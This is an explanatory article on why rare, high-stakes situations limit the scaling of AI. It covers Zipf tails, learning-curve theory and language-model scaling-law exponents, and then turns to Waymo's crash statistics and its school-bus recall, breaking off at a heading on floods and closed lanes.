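# Rare, high-stakes situations as a limit on scaling AI

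## What is a long-tail situation, and why does rarity matter?

Most AI systems today learn from examples. Developers train a model on millions or billions of images, sentences or driving clips and adjust its parameters a little after each batch, so the model tends to become good at whatever appears often in the examples. Long-tail situations are each rare, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a noticeable share of what happens. A model may have trained on only a handful of examples of any one kind, or on none. This is a serious problem in driving, medicine and emergency work, where rare cases often do the most harm.

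One long-tail situation is a motorcyclist who has come off the bike and lies in the road, facing oncoming traffic. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses this example to explain why self-driving software improves so slowly on rare dangers. The two write for Mobileye, which develops such software, and their essay also presents the company's own remedy. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) describes a comparable real event in Arizona, where a cyclist fell in front of one of the robotaxi company's cars and a human specialist took over from the software. Waymo later replayed the scene in simulation and concluded that the software would have responded safely, but this is the company's own assessment of a single event.

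Waymo's driving logs give some idea of how rare such scenes are. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of them for roadworks, debris, vehicles cutting in, encounters with pedestrians and other hard cases. An automatic filter picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of that, which left about 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. The exact share depends on what the reviewers counted as a hard case. Although a single driver rarely meets these scenes, a fleet that drives ten million miles would cover about 3,000 miles of them.

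The name "long tail" comes from a graph. Rank the kinds of situation from the most common to the least, plot how often each occurs, and the curve falls steeply at first and then runs on, low and long. A standard description of this shape is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has the probability

p_i = i^(−β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, use the formula to derive how slowly a simple network learns rare items, and point out that a smaller β means a heavier tail. The difference is large. With β = 2 and an endless list of kinds, the commonest kind accounts for 61% of everything that happens, and all the kinds below the hundredth place together account for 0.6%. With β = 1.25 the commonest accounts for only 22%, and the kinds below the hundredth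 place add up to 27%.

Testing achieves less when the tail is heavier. At a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, gave the example of a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles (*Software Risk and Autonomy*, 2018). If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up once in 100 million miles, so the engineers see every kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up once in 100 billion miles, so the engineers see only 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work if the tail is heavy.

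The number of kinds can be so large because scenes vary in many ways at once. Twenty yes-or-no features (whether it is dark, whether it is raining, whether someone is holding a sign) allow about a million combinations. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues more generally that the number of corners in a world grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, and that because each rare problem differs in kind from the others, a patch for one does not fix the rest. That last inference is too strong as a general rule, since a car that learns to brake for any large object in its path may have dealt with sofas, cows and fallen riders together. A reader's comment under the post also points out that real tails end somewhere; an insurer's losses, for example, stop once every building it covers has burned down.

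### Three ways to be missing from the training data

Engineers often call a situation that a system handles wrongly an edge case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data leave out or under-represent, however common it seems to people. High-visibility vests are everyday objects, but they are an edge case for a car whose developers kept it away from roadworks. A developer can check for such gaps by counting examples in the data. Koopman goes further and holds that every mistake by a self-driving car, barring an equipment fault, is by definition an edge case. Used that broadly, the term no longer helps explain why a mistake happened.

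Training data can lack a case for different reasons, which people often confuse. One is that the data were collected under other conditions. If developers record only sunny days, rain will be new to their system. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. If a training set contains dry roads and wet roads, a damp road falls between them, and in Koopman's account the system may arbitrarily treat it as either. A frozen or flooded road is far outside both groups, so the system has no basis for responding to it. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

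A case can also belong to the distribution that developers sampled and still be absent from their data because the sample was too small. For example, a record of a million Powerball tickets will almost certainly contain no jackpot. The odds are 1 in 292,201,338 per ticket, so a million tickets have about a 0.3% chance of including a winner. Someone who learned the payouts from that record alone would conclude that the top prize does not exist, even though jackpots are an ordinary part of the game. Koopman describes severe crashes as this sort of lottery in reverse, with very few winners per mile driven.

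Other long-tail situations combine familiar parts in a new way. Any good driving dataset includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a car may still encounter a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". The car doesn't need to stop for a stop sign folded back against the side of a school bus or one printed on a student's T-shirt. Learning to recognize more kinds of objects would not help a car that got these cases wrong, because the right action depends on how the objects relate to one another.

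New combinations are not always hard, though. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions. They used only test pictures whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. The models found the right picture for a caption about as well as they did with familiar combinations, but were slightly worse at finding the right caption for a picture. How often each object had appeared individually in the training data predicted success, with the rarest object limiting performance. The test covered only which objects were present. Wiedemer and colleagues expect harder cases, such as attaching the right attribute to the right object, to be less predictable. The hand on the pole is harder still, because the combination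 changes what the car has to do.

Rare cases are also easier to separate from foreign ones by definition than in a model's internal representation. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which an image is out-of-distribution only if its class is not among the training classes. In one experiment, a network trained on small photographs of ten classes, with 100 times as many pictures of the most common class as of the rarest. In the network's internal representation, the scarce classes, such as horses, ships and trucks, overlapped heavily with pictures from outside the ten. A detector for unfamiliar input that relies on such a representation will either flag legitimate rare cases or miss foreign ones. Starting from a network already trained on a larger image collection reduced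 the overlap.

### Risk, and what an average hides

How dangerous a situation is depends on its severity as well as its rarity. Engineers usually calculate risk as frequency times severity, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the EU AI Act's legal definitions, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In an invented example, a car scuffs its bumper once every 20,000 miles at a cost of $1,000, or 5 cents a mile. It also causes a death once every 100 million miles, which comes to 10 cents a mile if a regulator values a life at $10 million. The fatal crash is 5,000 times rarer than the scuff but carries twice the risk.

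Training and testing mostly ignore severity. The usual training procedure minimises the average error over all examples, so a situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If the fallen rider appears in one clip in ten million and the model gets every such clip wrong, its average accuracy drops by 0.00001 percentage points. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to correct the mistake. The mean time between failures, a common measure of reliability, can still look acceptable.

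Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this sort of error a reproducible failure, meaning one that persists across many variations of a situation. A one-off error on a single odd video frame disappears when the frame changes slightly. To tell the two apart, an engineer gathers many versions of the scene, with other riders, roads and light, and checks whether the model does markedly worse on them than it does on average. The distinction matters for safety because a reproducible failure can hurt someone each time the situation recurs. Mobileye has an interest in this point because its in-house tool looks for these failures, but the argument holds regardless of that interest.

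Medical imaging provided early evidence that averages hide such failures. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients that the training labels did not distinguish. A label such as "cancer" may cover a common slow form and a rare aggressive one, and a system can consistently miss the aggressive form while its overall score stays high. Researchers have since begun scoring subsets separately, though the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that industry leaderboards rarely publish such figures. Splitting the data by age, sex or hospital only partly solves the problem, because the subsets on which imaging systems fail do not always match the information developers have (*Beyond Metadata*,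 2026).

Average accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports how well various models judged whether a robot's situation was a safety failure. One open model, RoboBrain2.5, was right on 100% of the safe cases and 1.6% of the failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since superseded, was right on 91.2% of the safe cases and 52.8% of the failures. If one case in a hundred were a failure, RoboBrain2.5 would score 99.0% overall and GPT-5.5 would score 90.8%, so a buyer who went by the average would choose the model that misses nearly every failure.

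### How accuracy grows with the number of examples

The best-known measurement of how rarity affects a model's performance comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They studied 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate pictures from text, together with five of the image-and-caption datasets used to train such models. For 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, they counted the training examples in which both the picture and the caption contained the concept, and compared the count with how well the models handled it. They found a log-linear trend, in which performance on a concept rose by a roughly fixed amount each time its number of examples was multiplied by a fixed factor. Kandpal and colleagues had already reported a similar relationship for facts in language models.

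The trend held up under two checks. Models might do better on common concepts simply because more of the training pictures for those concepts closely resemble the test pictures, so Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million most similar examples from a dataset of 200 million. Performance fell overall, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions, with a different mix of concepts. In the real datasets, more than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent, and largely the same concepts were scarce in each, so a new crawl of the web would probably leave the same gaps.

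An invented example shows what a log-linear trend implies. Let accuracy on a concept be

accuracy = a + 10 · log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of examples, so that each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points. To move a concept from 20% to 80% takes 60 points, which is six tenfold increases, or a million times more examples. If the model reached 20% with 50 examples, it needs 50 million to reach 80%. And if the concept makes up a fixed share of whatever the developers collect, the whole dataset has to grow a millionfold too, unless they go looking for that concept in particular.

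How far this applies beyond the models in the study is uncertain. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the scarcest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard set of everyday images, but the gap was smaller for larger models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They mixed new tasks into a body of text at controlled frequencies, then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on that same text. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In a small model, updates from common tasks overwrite what the model has just learned from a rare one, while a larger model has room to keep both. The number of examples needed to learn a rare case therefore depends on the model as well as the case.

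Word frequency still affects recent language models. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that every base model tested assigned lower probability to grammatical sentences as the words in them became rarer. This is weaker evidence than a drop in accuracy would be, because a good language model should assign lower probability to rare words.

A situation can be rare even when every concept in it is common. "Motorcycle", "person" and "road" are all common, so a count of concepts like the one in the 2024 study would class the fallen rider as well covered. The study also did not include any systems that drive, diagnose patients or reason through a problem in steps before answering. Applying the log-linear trend to those systems is an argument by analogy, and it needs supporting evidence from driving, medicine or reasoning models.

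## How fast does the need for data grow as situations get rarer?

The log-linear trend records how certain image models behaved, without explaining why rare things cost so much data. Part of the explanation has nothing to do with neural networks. Suppose a fleet has logged a million events, engineers have sorted them into kinds, and 20,000 of the kinds have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event is of a kind missing from the log:

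chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / events seen = 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2%.

The reason is that any event in the log could have come last. It would then have been new if the log held no other event of its kind, which is true of exactly 20,000 of the million events. The estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the log, so a fleet that moves to a snowier city cannot rely on it. It also gives only the combined probability of all the missing kinds, without showing how many there are or how dangerous they might be.

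### A learner that only memorises

Good–Turing measures the gap at one moment. To work out how fast the gap closes, Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed about the simplest learner possible. It stores every example with its correct answer, recalls the answer when the same kind comes up again, and fails on any kind it has not met. Its error rate is therefore the very quantity that Good–Turing estimates. If kind i has probability p_i, the expected error after n examples is

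E(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

A situation of kind i causes an error only if none of the n examples included it, which has probability (1 − p_i)^n, and it then comes up, which has probability p_i.

For a Zipf distribution with β above 1, a rough derivation takes four steps:

1. After n examples the learner has probably met the kinds with a probability above 1/n and missed most of the rarer ones.
2. Because p_i is proportional to i^(−β), the border between the two groups lies near rank k = n^(1/β).
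3. All the kinds beyond rank k together have a probability proportional to k^(1−β).
4. Putting the second step into the third, the error falls in proportion to n^(−(β−1)/β).

With β = 2 the exponent is 0.5, so four times the data halves the error. With β = 1.25 the exponent is only 0.2, so halving the error takes 32 times the data, and cutting it a hundredfold takes 100^5, or 10^10, times the data. A kind of situation with probability p needs about 1/p examples, so no single kind is especially hard here. The need for data grows this fast because the learner has to learn ever rarer kinds, and each one removes less error than the one before.

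Hutter calls this learner totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, mainly because it cannot generalise from one kind to another. The power law also requires infinitely many kinds. If the number is finite, the error eventually falls exponentially, which is much faster. Hutter saw signs of this with the words of a real book, where the error fell faster than the fitted power law once the sample was large.

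Hutter's error rate weights each kind of situation by its frequency alone, which is a further complication for safety. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) separates how rare a kind is from how much it matters. If the probability of the r-th kind falls as r^(−β) and the error from not knowing it falls as r^(−w), the total error falls with the amount of data, n, as n^(−(w − 1)/β). Hutter's result is the special case w = β. In a hypothetical example, β = 2 and the harm done by each event grows as r^0.8. The expected harm from a kind, which is its frequency times its severity, then falls only as r^(−1.2), so w = 1.2. The number of errors shrinks with exponent 0.5 and the harm with exponent 0.1. Cutting errors a hundredfold would therefore take 10,000 times more data, while cutting harm by the same factor would take 10^20 times more.

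### Why a good learner has to keep one-off examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed that long-tailed data can make it necessary to memorize unusual examples, although machine learning textbooks warn against doing so. Suppose a collection of n pictures contains a single example of an unusual bird. Birds like it may make up about 1/n of all pictures, in which case the label will be useful again, or the picture may be an outlier that will never recur. A learner can't tell which from one example, so if it discards all one-off examples to get rid of the outliers, it loses the useful ones too.

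Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 samples from 50,000 kinds, with Zipf frequencies and β = 1. About 17% of the samples are one-offs, meaning the only sample of their kind. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. Feldman assumes that the rest of the data does not reveal the right label for a one-off. When it does, as with a new breed of dog that looks like other dogs, memorising the one-off adds little.

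Anything that limits memorisation should then reduce accuracy most on rare cases. Differentially private training does this by restricting how much any single example can influence a model. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, and other work in which models trained this way mostly got outliers or atypical examples wrong.

### When common examples drown out rare ones

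Hutter's learner keeps a separate entry for each kind, whereas in a neural network all kinds share the same weights. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that this sharing greatly increases the data needed to learn rare kinds. In their construction, 90% of the examples are of one common kind that has two equally correct answers, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, and each example is labeled with one of them at random. The other 10% are of rare kinds, which have Zipf frequencies and one correct answer each. The network has a single hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example in the direction that reduces the error on it.

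If a rare kind of situation appears with probability p at each training step, training must move the network's weights in one particular direction for the network to handle it correctly. Over T steps, this kind of situation appears about pT times and pushes the weights in that direction each time, so the total signal is about pT.

Meanwhile the common examples keep pushing too, even once the network has correctly learned that both answers are equally likely. An example labelled "left" pushes one way and an example labelled "right" pushes the other. These pushes average zero, but their sum drifts like a random walk and reaches a typical size of √T. Only a fraction of about 1/√d points along the direction that the rare kind needs, where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and

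signal / noise ≈ pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

Reliable learning needs this ratio to be at least about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²). A kind ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times more steps, while Hutter's learner would need ten times more examples. The border between learned and unlearned kinds is now at a probability proportional to 1/√T instead of 1/T. The same four steps of reasoning as before give an error that falls with exponent (β − 1)/(2β), half of Hutter's. If every training step uses a fresh example, the number of steps equals the number of examples.

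| Tail exponent β | Exponent, memorising learner | Data for a hundredfold cut in error | Exponent, network with noise | Data for a hundredfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 10^4 times | 0.25 | 10^8 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 10^6 times | 0.17 | 10^12 times |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 10^10 times | 0.10 | 10^20 times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks scale even worse, because noise would compound from layer to layer. They offer no proof or experiment to support this.

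### Does the noise really halve the exponent?

The factor d in the formula reduces the number of steps needed by more than the table suggests. With d = 4,000, a kind that makes up one example in a thousand would need only 250 steps to rise above the noise, fewer than the 1,000 or so it would take for one example to appear. The quadratic penalty starts to matter for kinds rarer than about one in d. A kind that makes up one example in a million would need 250 million steps, compared with about a million for one example to appear. Many dangerous road scenes are probably that rare, so the penalty could still matter for driving.

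The derivation also has a gap. The essay's appendix constructs an ideal set of weights in which each hidden unit that handles rare examples stays off for common ones. An example does not update a unit that it leaves off, so once the network gets close to these weights, common examples stop disturbing what it has learned about rare ones. The noise argument applies to the period before this separation, and the essay does not work out how long that period lasts.

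Ambiguous answers alone do not slow learning this much. When Hutter added random label errors to the memorising learner's data, the exponent for Zipf data stayed the same, because errors about one kind did not affect what the learner stored about another. Large networks can also retain rare examples. Feldman notes that deep image classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training examples, including one-offs. But these classifiers usually train on the same data many times, whereas large language models train on most of their text only once, which is closer to the essay's setting.

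The training method also affects how fast the need for data grows. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight by the recent size of its gradients. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a simplified stand-in called sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only for direction. Ordinary gradient descent takes small steps for rare words because their gradients are small, whereas sign descent moves their weights as far as those of common words.

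Their model predicts each word from the one before it. With a vocabulary of V words and β = 1, gradient descent needs nearly V steps to reach a small error, while sign descent needs about √V. They estimate that sign descent needs about a hundred times fewer steps for typical vocabularies, and tests on real web text agreed with the theory. But the advantage disappears for β above 1, the range that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider, because sign descent then needs more steps as the vocabulary grows and gradient descent does not.

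Kunstner and Bach also compute every step from the whole dataset, so their model has no sampling noise. This makes it a poor test of whether Adam would suppress such noise, and it measures progress by computation rather than new data. For β above 1, however, their gradient descent reduces the error with exponent (β − 1)/β, the same as Hutter's learner. The exponent is not halved when there is no noise, which supports the essay's diagnosis but leaves open how much noise remains in a modern training run.

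Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's commercial position is another reason for care. They direct the essay's warning at end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data straight into steering and braking, and they refer readers to Mobileye's own remedy. They had opposed such systems ten years earlier on other grounds, arguing in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that separate modules are easier to verify. If an accident requires three safeguards to fail together, each fails once in a million cases and the failures are nearly independent, the joint probability is about 10^(−18). Near-independence is a large assumption in rare situations, where one snowstorm may blind several sensors at once.

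### Learning rules instead of cases

Real scenes and sentences share structure, but Hutter's learner and the 2026 essay both treat rare kinds as unrelated items, each with its own answer. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, trained deep networks on artificial languages in which symbols expand into other symbols level by level, much as a sentence breaks into phrases and then words. At one level, the expansion rules had Zipf frequencies, so some were common and others rare.

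When networks classified whole sequences, their error fell with Hutter's exponent, but only after a long initial phase whose length depended on the hierarchy. For networks predicting the next symbol, the exponent depended on the hierarchy and was the same for every Zipf exponent tested. Any given sequence was extremely unlikely to recur, so the networks could not have achieved these results by memorising whole sequences and had to learn and reuse the rules.

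Even when rules share structure, a network in Cagnetta and colleagues' analysis cannot deduce a rare rule from the common ones, and it needs a number of examples inversely proportional to the rule's frequency. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP copes fairly well with new combinations of familiar objects. A car could likewise handle an unfamiliar mix of known rules with little extra data, yet still need examples of a worker holding a stop sign to learn that it means "wait".

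The same experiments are relevant to the noise argument. In the simplest artificial language, the next symbol was often ambiguous, as in the essay's common examples. The loss of a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) nevertheless approached the best achievable value with Hutter's full exponent. This shows that a network with shared weights can learn at the faster rate even when the data are ambiguous. However, the experiments were designed to study cases where data are scarce and computation is plentiful, so they do not rule out a halved exponent for a network that sees each example once.

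### Which exponent did Chinchilla have?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their slow rate with measurements on language models. They cite the "Chinchilla law", named after a DeepMind model, for an exponent below 0.1, which is what their formula gives at β = 1.25. The figure actually matches an earlier paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted

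L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095,

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), D is the number of training tokens and D_c is a constant. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fitted a different formula to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

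Here N is the number of parameters. The constant 1.69 comes from the unpredictability of text itself, so no amount of data removes it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected data exponent is 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) obtained 0.353 from runs on another text collection, assuming equal exponents for data and model size.

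| Fit | Data exponent | Floor | Data needed to cut the data term a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | none | about 10^21 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.285 (printed as 0.28) | 1.69 | about 10 million times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 1.87 | about 470,000 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 1.82 | about 290,000 times |

Leaving out the floor can produce a small exponent by itself. According to the corrected formula, increasing the training data of a model of unlimited size from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers its total loss from 2.88 to 2.01 and the part due to limited data from 1.06 to 0.20. A power law without a floor, fitted to the two totals, has an exponent of about 0.08, although the part due to limited data shrinks with an exponent of 0.366. The two original teams also trained their models differently,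 so the floor may not explain the whole discrepancy.

The correction removes the essay's main empirical support for an exponent of 0.1 but does not affect the derivation. A 290,000-fold increase in data is still infeasible for most purposes. None of these exponents measures mistakes in rare situations, because the loss is an average over all text.

The 10^20 figure is not a forecast either. Kaplan and colleagues varied their training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, a factor of about a thousand, and expected the curve to flatten eventually. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula by fitting it to runs that used less compute and predicting the results of runs that used up to 50 times more. The predictions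 got worse as the difference in compute grew.

Word frequencies do not fit the theory well either. The essay describes β = 2 as a moderate tail like that of natural language, but Hutter puts β for words near 1, as do Kunstner and Bach. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) reports values below 1 for two standard text collections. At β = 1 both exponents in the theory fall to zero, and at or below that value the probabilities in an infinite Zipf list cannot sum to 1. Language models do improve with more data, so something besides the frequency of single words must determine how fast they improve.

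The relevant units may be larger or more abstract than words. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) assumes that data consist of learnable patterns with Zipf frequencies, and subtracts the floor before analysing the rest. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text matched the prediction without further fitting. The essay gives no measured value of β for driving, so its value of 1.25 is an illustration.

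### The heavy tail ceiling

Developers who test a car, fix whatever goes wrong and test again face a version of the same problem. Koopman (2018) called the point at which this stops helping the "heavy tail testing ceiling". In his example, a car meets about 1,000 unsafe surprises in a billion miles of testing. If they come from 100 equally likely kinds, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero. If they come from 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises are the only ones of their kind in the test, so the estimate is 99%. Engineers can calculate this estimate from their own log without knowing how many kinds exist.

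In Koopman's example, the ceiling depends on how much testing is practical, because the list of kinds is finite. With 100,000 equally likely kinds, testers would have met 99% of them after about 460 billion miles, assuming that every fix worked and caused no new faults. An endless Zipf tail with β = 1.25 would require far more testing. Under Hutter's formula, reducing the error that remains after a billion miles to a hundredth of its level would take 10^19 miles.

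*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* recommends generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situation. If each repair covered 100 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would form 1,000 classes, and driving the same billion miles would reveal about 63% of the classes. Repairing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to about 2.7 million, compared with 1.01 million when each repair covers a single kind.

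## How do driverless cars handle rare events on the road?

Waymo's robotaxis make it possible to check in real traffic whether fixes for rare failures work without causing new faults. They have driven enough miles to give a meaningful crash rate, which is very low. But their failures around school buses, floodwater and closed lanes have led to a series of safety recalls, and some of these failures recurred after a recall.

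### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with what Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places, the cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 82% fewer with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. That works out to about 3 serious crashes instead of an expected 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024. Because there were so few serious crashes, the 95% figure could be off by chance alone, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

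Waymo calculates the human benchmark itself. It starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes varies widely by location, and is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

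Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. That estimate comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by city. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction.

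Waymo publishes the data behind the calculation, so other researchers can repeat it. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan praised the attention paid to differences between the human-driver and robotaxi data, in a statement that Waymo (2026) published with an earlier update.

The comparison group is easier to dispute than the arithmetic. The benchmark includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, as well as old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo agrees that sober drivers would set a higher standard, but says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate their local crash rate. The comparison also can't adjust for time of day, and it combines results from every version of the software. It has no separate result for deaths, because the fleet has not yet driven enough miles to produce one.

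A more important limit for rare events is that Waymo's crash rate counts only crashes in which something touches its car, which matches how police records treat human drivers. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or drives past a school bus without hitting anyone, the rate doesn't change. Koopman argues that a dangerous event is a safety problem even when it happens to cause no harm, and that a growing fleet can't rely on luck.

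The results by type of crash suggest where the advantage comes from:

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side or changing lanes | 68 | 12 | −82% |
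| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for 389 of the roughly 841 injury crashes avoided. Crossing an intersection is one of the most common things a car does, and the fleet has done it many millions of times.

### The school-bus case

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to students getting off on one side, then drove past the extended stop arm on the other. The regulator opened an investigation in October.

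More cases came from Austin, where the school district documented 19 illegal passes by late November. In one, the car went by while a student was still in the road (Michigan Public (2025)). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused and said it believed a recent update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

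NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

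This fault began when a change to one part of the software disrupted another. The cars had driven near school buses before August without it, so a shortage of examples does not explain it well. An update meant to improve one thing can create a new rare failure.

The passes continued after the update. Austin had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven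 vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

The software's first response that morning was correct and a person made the final error, but the car would not have needed that person's help if it could recognise the signals reliably. The five other drivers also broke this rule, although one bus stop is too little evidence to estimate how often people do.

The Austin district also tried to help train the cars to stop for its buses, but the attempt did not work, according to the headline of a March 2026 WIRED report. Koopman cites the report as evidence that retraining on an edge case may fail to fix it. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning is the cause, since engineers may struggle to find the training data that will remove an unwanted behavior, but calls this speculation. Neither the August fault nor the January mistake directly supports that explanation.

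In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The cars also drove far more after the update, so this does not prove that it had no effect. Waymo released the faulty software widely in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the last car received the update, when its fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. Nearly 40 school weeks then passed before the new inquiry, and weekly mileage rose to more than 4 million.

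On these rough figures, the fleet drove at least four times as far in term time after the update as before it. If the failure rate had not changed, and if NHTSA's count runs up to November 2026, at least 80% of the incidents should have come after the update. A smaller majority would mean that the update reduced the rate but did not eliminate the problem.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. But citations are an incomplete measure, since Waymo linked only 12 of them to the original fault, while Austin alone documented 19 passes that autumn. Schools were also closed for part of the period since March.

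### Floods and closed lanes

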